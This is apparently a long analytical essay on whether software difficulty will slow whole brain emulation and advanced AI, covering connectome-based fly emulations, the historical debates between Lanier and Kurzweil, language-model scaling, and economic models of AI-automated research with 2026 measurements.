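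The other commenter also expected a brain to tolerate small errors better than software does. A slightly wrong model might behave like someone with a fever or a few drinks, which the commenter thought would still be impressive. The programmer considered moving an algorithm from "meat" to silicon more than a minor detail. They were partly talking about different things. The commenter meant modeling every neuron, and agreed that rewriting the brain's algorithms in a cleaner form was probably intractable.

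The programmer's doubts are reasonable, because emulators have to reproduce behaviour that nobody documented. Some games for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, changed the picture in memory while the machine was still drawing it, and some emulators reproduce this by simulating the television's electron beam. Evolution had far longer than the game programmers to produce such tricks, and nothing required them to be tidy. In the same discussion, another person likened emulation to porting "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that any part may affect any other.

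However, simulating the electron beam required detailed knowledge of the old machine and a faster new one, not a program of unprecedented size. The emulator bsnes, which aimed to reproduce the Super Nintendo exactly, needed a processor running at about 3 GHz, although the console's own ran at under 4 MHz. If an exact brain emulator carried a similar overhead of about 840 times, the Roadmap's trends imply a delay of 11 to 19 years. Tangled biology is therefore mainly a reason to expect more research and more computation.

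### Whether a brain has clean layers

Engineers design computers in layers. A web browser works on any processor that carries out the right instructions. The processor's temperature doesn't matter as long as it stays within limits, so an emulation of the processor can leave it out. In 2009 a post in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that brain emulation assumes a similar division in the brain, although nobody knows which physical details the copy can leave out.

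Its example was an IBM project that had announced a "cat-scale" simulation. The researchers had treated the neuron as the basic unit and ignored nearly everything smaller, without showing that it was safe to ignore. They could have simplified the neurons further, simulated more of them on the same computer and called the result "human-scale" with as little justification.

Defenders of emulation often reply that neurons are noisy, so the brain cannot depend on every small detail. The post says this may be true, but that nobody knows which details are noise. Small errors might cancel out, or they might build up until the copy behaves quite differently from the original. A physicist commented that a jet engine is not a computer either, yet computers can simulate one. But the air in a jet engine is turbulent, and Sandberg and Bostrom use turbulence to illustrate a system whose small-scale details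 matter. Engineers rely on approximations that they check against real engines, but no such check exists yet for a whole brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom state the same assumption and call it *scale separation*. At some level between atoms and the whole brain, the larger processes must be insensitive to the exact details of the smaller ones. If no such level exists, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The evidence is mixed, since they cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decision, but people lose many neurons over a lifetime and remain recognisably themselves. The possibility that no such level exists is a serious objection to emulation, but it doesn't support the inverse Moore's law, because emulation would then fail however good programmers became.

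### Byrnes's case for reverse engineering

Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms and their relevance to AI, thinks researchers will have to understand the brain before they can copy it. He contrasts the program he expects with a copy made without that understanding, whose source code would be a very long list of neurons, such as neuron 782384364, with the properties and connections of each. The program he expects would contain readable learning algorithms, with names such as "value function", and a scan would supply the numbers that make up one person's memories and beliefs.

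His examples are mechanisms that a map of connections would miss. When a mother breastfeeds, certain neurons release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, which instead signal through their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses from the properties of the cells, and only had one in 2008. If they had wanted only the pulses, they could have written a rule that produced one every few minutes.

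Another example is that people and animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes or after several days. Some neurons must therefore keep a chemical record of the taste for hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data. Many neurons also have receptors that set off long chains of chemical reactions, which can have almost any effect over almost any length of time.

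Although an emulation might not need to breastfeed or avoid bad oysters, Byrnes answers that such mechanisms are probably common, and that something similar may help people recall an idea from a few hours earlier. He also worries about debugging. If a blind copy misbehaves, its makers will not know whether a missing detail is trivial or vital, because they do not know what the part is for.

This is a strong argument that emulation needs more neuroscience, but it does little to support premise 1. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional components, because about 20,000 genes have to specify both those and the rest of the body. If there are 3,000 components and each takes 1,000 lines of code, which is only a guess, the whole program would have 3 million lines, less than a tenth of the Linux kernel. Even at 10,000 lines each, it would be smaller than the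 kernel, and most of the effort would go into finding out what to write.

One reply to Byrnes proposes avoiding the biology by making detailed recordings of a mouse's senses and movements and training an artificial neural network to behave the same way. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, that would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it did not.

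### What researchers have built so far

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of its connections in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the map can reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, but nobody has a faithful emulation of the whole worm. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

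The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that the amount of code is not the main obstacle, since it has not been fully emulated even though a program for its 302 neurons would be small. Researchers still lack good measurements of how its cells and synapses behave, partly because its neurons are so tiny. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

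The largest complete maps so far are of the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring, or *connectome*, of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year Philip Shiu and his colleagues used it to build a leaky integrate-and-fire model. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, only the model's connections and the number of contacts between each pair of cells come directly from the map. A program predicted from the images which chemical each synapse uses, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because they could not measure these for each one.

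Even so, when Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis for feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in between should take part. The team tested such predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies, and some held up while others failed. Press reports put the model's accuracy at 91 or 95 per cent, but the study concentrated on feeding and grooming, so neither figure measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

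In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, attached the model to a simulated fly body and announced the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the connection. Every 15 milliseconds, the system turns events such as touching food into currents in the relevant sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a handful of output neurons. Two control turning, one sets walking speed and one extends the proboscis.

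The video shows a fly walking, grooming and eating, but much of the movement does not come from the scanned brain. FlyWire did not map the rest of the body, so the system links brain signals to movement patterns in the body model instead of tracing the real motor neurons, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*. The virtual fly also cannot form long-term memories, because its synapses never change. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had not released the code that joins brain and body, which is the only new part. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

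A more complete map followed on 3 September 2026. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, and has about 166,700 neurons. Three institutions had worked on it for ten years, and correcting errors had taken 44 person-years. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that two days later, a graduate student had a simulation of the mapped nervous system flying a virtual insect around the game Minecraft. He wrote the program with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

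That is roughly 10,000 working days of correcting data and two days of programming. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the student relied on existing software and nobody has shown that his insect behaves like a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations that spread online that month and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. A fly that appeared to play the music game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. A lively video is weak evidence of an emulation, because it is easy to write a program that does something with a connectome.

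Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with activity in the same animal. But people had fully checked only a small minority of the nerve fibres in the map.

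### What holds up each stage

Scanning is limited more by equipment and money than by code. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. The images would show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about the proteins in it that determine how it responds.

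In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to upload people before 2040, the researcher known as davidad argues that proteins matter because they control the brain's electrical processing. People think too fast for chemicals to travel further than the gap at a synapse, so he concludes that the rest of the processing must be electrical. It therefore depends on voltage differences, which exist only across cell membranes and are controlled by proteins in them. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that measuring these proteins will be a serious obstacle. His argument from speed applies better to answering a question than to learning or mood, where Byrnes's slower mechanisms matter.

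Better software would help most at the interpretation stage. A fibre one millimetre long passes through about 33,000 slices if each is 30 nanometres thick. A tracing program that goes wrong once in every 10,000 slices will make about three mistakes on that fibre, and 33 on a fibre one centimetre long. Each mistake can cut a neuron in two or join it to a neighbour, so people have to find and correct them. Proofreading the male fly's map took about half an hour per neuron. At that rate a mouse brain would take 18,500 person-years and a human brain about 23 million, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace. The Wellcome estimate for proofreading a mouse brain was $7 to $21 billion, many times the cost of the images.

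The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Most of the saving would have to come from programs that make fewer mistakes or correct their own. The software still missing for mapping is therefore a more accurate image-recognition program, which would need to run more times for a larger brain but would not need more code.

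Running the model is the easiest stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and that researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain with simplified neurons. Those simulations do not reproduce any particular person's brain, because nobody has a human wiring diagram. For mammals, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, which the Roadmap's table of operations per second does not cover.

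Neuroscientists are still working out the rules that the program should follow, especially the rules for learning. An emulation whose synapses never changed might hold a conversation but would not remember it the next day. Researchers also have not agreed on whether a model must include hormones, gene activity or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

Testing a brain emulation requires both neuroscience and data. Suppose neuron C fires whenever A and B do, and A and B always fire together. No recording, however long, can show which of them drives C, so an experimenter has to silence one and see whether C still fires. A brain model has millions of uncertainties like this. One participant in the davidad discussion worried about "endless parameter-fiddling", in which researchers keep adjusting a bad model until it fits the recordings. The field has no standard test for an emulation, and nobody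 has yet recorded every spike from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, compared with 32-fold for transistors under Moore's law. At the fivefold rate, a thousandfold improvement would take about 43 years.

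Schons, who led the 2025 report, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if emulations of smaller brains succeed first. A human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. That uncertainty is several times the delay a program ten times slower would cause.

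## Advanced AI: learned programs, and AI that writes software

Someone who builds an AI from scratch has no brain scan to supply the contents of its mind. The AI systems that now hold conversations and write code get their abilities from training, and programmers wrote very little of their contents by hand. In 2000 it was natural to assume that programmers would have to write those contents themselves, which would have made premise 1 plainly true. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research that improves their successors.

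### Lanier's layers

Lanier doubted that a neural network would ever rewrite the operating system beneath it, because he thought a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. He wrote that in both software and nature, slow layers protect places where faster change can happen. Operating systems change more slowly than the applications that run on them, and browsers change more slowly than web pages. But he thought the slow layers usually determine the character of the whole. His software example was the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, which anyone could write quickly but which would look much like all the others. He suspected that this trade-off between the speed and extent of change was inherent.

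Some fast layers have more freedom than those in these examples. An applet could do only what the browser permitted, but the code around a neural network restricts its weights (the numbers that training sets) much less, because a large enough network can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. The weights are a fast layer that has changed a great deal. Developers replace them every few months, and networks with very similar code now translate, transcribe speech and write software.

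The slow layers are still there, as Lanier expected, and most large models train on Linux. But models have started to alter the software they depend on. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to algorithms and a program tests them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve's improvements cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. In a much larger change, the port of Bun to Rust, a model rewrote half a million lines of the software that its own tool, Claude Code, runs on. Sumner chose the job and supplied the tests, and Bun is not an operating system, but the port is close to what Lanier thought would not happen.

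### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware was necessary but not sufficient. However, he denied that software was standing still. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, because three or four of his employees could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means four, the work took about 14 person-months instead of 144, a tenfold gain. Doubling every six years would give an 18-fold gain over 25 years. The two figures roughly agree, though they rest on one manager's memory of different projects.

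His more important claim was that an intelligent program need not be enormously complicated. He worked on pattern recognition, where programmers used neural networks and other self-organising methods. Such programs can behave in complex ways that their designers did not write or predict, and he thought they avoided the brittleness of explicit rules.

Kurzweil supported this with an argument from the genome. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and he put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Recording the brain's connections would take about a million times as much space. He concluded that the genome specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves through experience. At 40 bytes a line, 23 million bytes is about 575,000 lines of code, slightly more than Bun. According to *Kurzweil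 vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he had by then raised the figure to 50 million bytes, which is still only about 1.25 million lines.

The biologist PZ Myers called the argument deeply flawed and irrelevant in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He also complained that Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists already knew about the brain or explained how they would learn the rest. Both men agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone.

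The main weakness of the argument is that a genome does nothing without a living cell, whose chemistry folds proteins and carries signals, much as a 1,000-line program may need a 20,000-line library. Someone who wanted to run the genome on a computer would also have to write code for that chemistry. A short program can also be hard to find, just as a thief may have to try a million combinations to open a safe with a six-digit code. The genome is therefore good evidence that intelligence can grow from a modest specification in the right surroundings, but poor evidence about how soon people will find another one.

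Kurzweil expected researchers to find the software by reverse engineering the brain, region by region. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain by 2020, and that the software would follow around 2030. He was right that programs would learn most of what Lanier expected programmers to write. But today's language models draw little on detailed models of brain regions.

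### The plateau in speech recognition

Kurzweil's best example of progress was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and required the speaker to pause between them. In 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech.

Nine years later, Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* (2010) that this progress had ended. Speech recognition accuracy on ordinary conversation had levelled off at about 80 per cent in 2001, compared with up to 98 per cent for people. More data and faster computers no longer helped, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found nothing had changed when they checked in 2006. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had moved its money elsewhere. Fortner blamed the method, which guessed words from statistics about sounds and word sequences. Its core dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Many people had expected speech recognition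 to lead to artificial intelligence, and he thought this had failed too.

EconLog (2010), an economics blog, cited the case as an argument against forecasts of brain emulation based on computing power. One reader objected that Fortner's graph showed a test that ended in 2002, so it could not show later progress, and that it left out another test with improvements up to 2004. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the industry magazine *Speech Technology*, likened Fortner to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the Moon.

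Progress resumed almost at once. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced part of the old method with a deep (many-layered) neural network and made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard, the collection of telephone conversations behind Fortner's graph. By 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent, the same as that of the professional transcribers it tested, who made more mistakes than Fortner had thought people did.

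He was right about the plateau, though. For about a decade, faster hardware could not replace the missing software, as premise 4 states. But he wrongly assumed that this software would have to contain a deep understanding of grammar and meaning that somebody had worked out first. Researchers instead needed a more general learning method that could use the data and computing power they already had. A forecaster in 2010 had no good way to know whether finding one would take one year or thirty.

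### A short program with billions of weights

The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks the history of AI has repeatedly gone this way. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton 2019) argues that general methods that use computation have beaten all others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation available were fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which helps for a while. Fortner quotes an IBM researcher's joke that his speech system improved every time he fired a linguist.

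Language models are the extreme case. In Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program written for teaching and experiments, about 300 lines of Python define the network and another 300 train it. This code is enough to reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million weights.

So few lines can describe so many weights because the network repeats one pattern. It represents each fragment of a word as a list of *d* numbers and passes the list through *L* identical layers. In each layer, four tables of *d* × *d* weights let a fragment draw on the fragments before it, and two tables of *d* × 4*d* weights process the result. That makes 4*d*² + 8*d*², so

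number of weights ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*²

| Model | Layers (*L*) | Width (*d*) | Formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 124 million |
| Largest GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 174 billion | 175 billion |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from a table with an entry for each word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The network grows 1,400-fold from the first row to the last, but a programmer can make the larger one by changing only a few numbers in the definition.

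Training sets the weights. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, measures how wrong it was, and replaces each weight *w* with

*w* − η × (∂error/∂*w*)

where the last term is how much the error would change if *w* rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The weights interact with each other far more than the parts of any well-designed program, but no person has to check the interactions, because the calculation takes account of all of them at once.

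The 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a much larger library that does the mathematics. But Karpathy has also written a version in about 1,000 lines of C that does not use PyTorch, so the library mainly provides speed and convenience. A company that trains a leading model needs far more code, but that code does not have to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

Larger programs still take more work to produce, but machines now do most of it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, and a larger network needs proportionally more text to make good use of its size. Computation therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much. This would have severely slowed progress if people had to do the work. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the computation used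 in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, enough for networks to double in size each year.

In 2010, another EconLog reader suggested that the difficulty of programming rises exponentially for each linear gain in what a program can do. This is a fair description of language models if "computation" replaces "programming", because their scores on broad measures of capability rise by roughly the same amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor. The law that critics feared may be real, but computation has been growing exponentially, which the number of programmers could never do for long.

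### What people still have to maintain

Learned systems still have some of the problems of large programs. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described them in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. "Technical debt" is programmers' name for shortcuts that make later work harder. The paper points out that the learning code is a small part of a working system, and that most of the rest collects and checks data, manages machines and delivers results. In a mature system, at least 95 per cent of the code might only connect general-purpose packages to everything else.

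They also gave the rule that changing anything changes everything. Suppose a bank trains a model that uses income, postcode and account history to predict whether customers will repay a loan. If the bank starts recording income differently and retrains the model, the weights on postcode and account history will shift too, so the bank may refuse a customer whose records have not changed. This is the opposite of Parnas's information hiding. A developer who trains a language model to remove one bad behaviour has to test whether its other behaviour has changed.

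The paper is now mostly of historical interest, because one general model can replace many of the small ones it described. But training such a model is itself a large engineering job. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Its software recovered from nearly all of them automatically, and the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful work.

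Reliability is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds at most of the tasks people give it, but less often at tasks that would take a person longer. A simple model shows how far reliability can lag behind capability. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. It will then complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks, but reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real systems can do better by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

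*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises developers' own test reports from 2026, which also show uneven results. On optimisation problems, where a program can score each attempt, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they often failed at complex debugging. Newer models have appeared since those tests. Lanier expected debugging to overwhelm large projects, so slower progress there would matter more than slower progress in writing new code.

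Learned programs also fail differently from ordinary ones. A language model is much less brittle in Lanier's sense, because it usually copes with a misspelt question, whereas a misplaced character in an ordinary program may stop it altogether. But when the model is wrong, it may produce a fluent answer with no sign of the error, so someone has to check it.

### When AI does the research

Everything so far concerns the difficulty of building an AI with people doing the research. If AI does the research, better software also means more researchers. In the model of research from the section on algorithms, software efficiency *A* grows at the rate *g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β), and the returns to research *r* are λ/β. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and

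*g* = *c* · (*kA*)^λ · *A*^(−β) = *ck*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each later doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
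| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

With an *r* of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. No program can be infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The table also shows that a field with an *r* of 0.8 would still achieve ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in 25 years with no new chips and no human researchers, so the threshold makes less difference than people sometimes suggest.

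*Why AI may not foom*, an early post on the subject, reaches the same condition without algebra. It sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the software's quality. If each tier takes more than twice as much work as the last, growth is slower than exponential. The post adds that an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers would at first make progress only as fast as they do. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise identifies the returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue.

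The value of *r* can be above 1 even if ideas become harder to find. In the row for 1.25, β is 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that improvements can need more and more work while progress speeds up in calendar time. This is the most direct answer to premise 3, because it holds even if critics are right that software keeps getting harder to improve.

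However, the two-line derivation leaves out human researchers. While some research tasks still need a person, extra copies of an AI may only add to the work waiting for that person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better software. More copies of the AI can run on each chip, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. A million copies of a model with poor judgement about which experiments are worth doing could help a company less than one model with slightly better judgement.

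A loop can also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computation, and AI makes the first a hundred times as efficient but cannot improve the second. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole is slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on the first stage can save at most another 0.5 units.

### Whether experiments need too many chips

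AI researchers test most ideas by training networks, which takes computing power. If AI adds a huge number of researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *K* is computing power for research, *L* is the amount of thinking, and both matter equally at the start, research effort is

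*R* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose the amount of thinking rises a hundredfold and *K* stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and no amount of thinking could more than double it. If σ is 1, the borderline case, research effort rises tenfold. If σ is 2.58, it rises 35-fold.

When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, as before. When σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed human staff would then already be making faster and faster progress.

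Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written several of the main studies of this feedback, doubts that a shortage of chips would stop it. He argues that better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, and that more efficient algorithms let each experiment run on less computing power. Sceptics answer that people cannot trust an idea until they have tried it at nearly full size. The transformer results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support both sides, because small experiments would have picked the better design but badly understated its advantage at full size.

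Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If the price of computing relative to wages falls by 10 per cent and a company's computing per employee rises by more than 10 per cent, σ is above 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace computing quite easily.

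They then tried a second version, which counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. These get more expensive as models grow, even though chips get cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The underlying model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

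Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for research. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took nine times as much computing as final training runs. The ratio's size would not matter if it were constant, but figures this far apart give no reason to think it was. The first estimate is doubtful because investors gave these companies far more money in the same years that chips became cheaper, so the companies might have bought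 many more chips even at the old prices.

Epoch AI has mostly pointed out how little anyone knows. Writing for it in 2025, Anson Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate needs experiments. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing and see which teams made more progress, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. In July 2026 Epoch AI published a report by the economist Phil Trammell on a further obstacle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the report among its references. Even fully automated research could be limited by how much of the work can happen in parallel. If a test takes three months to run, a thousand extra researchers cannot make it finish sooner. In the model, such limits mean a lower λ and so a lower *r*.

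The number of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. The total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If σ is low, research would still speed up as fast as companies could add computing. The dispute is therefore about whether software could suddenly outpace hardware, and a low σ gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

### What the measurements from 2026 show

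AI is doing much more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks by how much Claude does. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work with no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 4 work rose from less than 1 per cent of the total in February to 26 per cent in August, when no work had yet reached level 5.

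Like the share of code that AI writes, this figure does not measure how much faster the work goes. Even if the 26 per cent that Claude leads took people no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

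OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how useful its researchers find the models, but it measures an input to research, not the resulting progress. If research effort is growing that fast while software improves only at its usual rate, the returns to research are lower than they seemed.

The most careful attempt to put the pieces together is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues. Their condition for acceleration without more people or chips is

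(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithms, staff and computing had all been growing roughly threefold a year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when computation is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

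One estimate of the actual figure uses Anthropic engineers' own report that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown no clear benefit in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

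The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the human part of the work. If staff account for a third of research spending, as one estimate suggests, making them four times as productive would raise total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point. But the threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the engineers' figure. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but their conclusion depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can check. They also expect the effect of each point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

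Measures of the results look steadier than measures of the work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on tasks from real research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates chosen. Ordinary growth would produce about the same rise. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, their product is 13.5, and 6.5 × ln(13.5) is about 17 points. If AI that does research were accelerating progress, the yearly rise would be getting larger, and there is no clear sign of that so far.

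AI may have contributed to progress even though the line has stayed steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping the line straight takes more research effort each year, and AI may now be supplying part of it. Any effect on the index could also appear late, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research before February 2026 and new methods take months to reach a finished model. Still, the evidence suggests that software progress has not slowed as the inverse Moore's law predicts, and that it has not yet become self-accelerating.

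### How forecasts allow for difficult software

Kurzweil simply allowed ten more years for the software than for the hardware, and gave no formula for the gap.

Ajeya Cotra dealt with software more systematically in her 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, a well-known forecast of when AI will transform the economy. She estimated how much computation training such an AI would take with the methods of 2020, then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress now looks slow. Halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement a thousandfold in 25 years, but the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues use would do it in a little over six.

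Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback from AI to research and explicitly includes returns that fall as software improves. He gave roughly even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all mental work to being able to do all of it. In his model, difficult software and a shortage of chips both lengthen that period, and the result is sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured well.

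Many recent forecasts avoid the question by extending a trend in what AI can do. The trend already reflects any difficulty with large programs or scarce ideas, but extending it assumes that the inputs will keep growing at the same rate. The staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, a company with 5,000 employees would need almost 490,000 in five years. For the trend to continue, either AI would have to do most of the additional work before then, or progress would have to depend on something other than more researchers.

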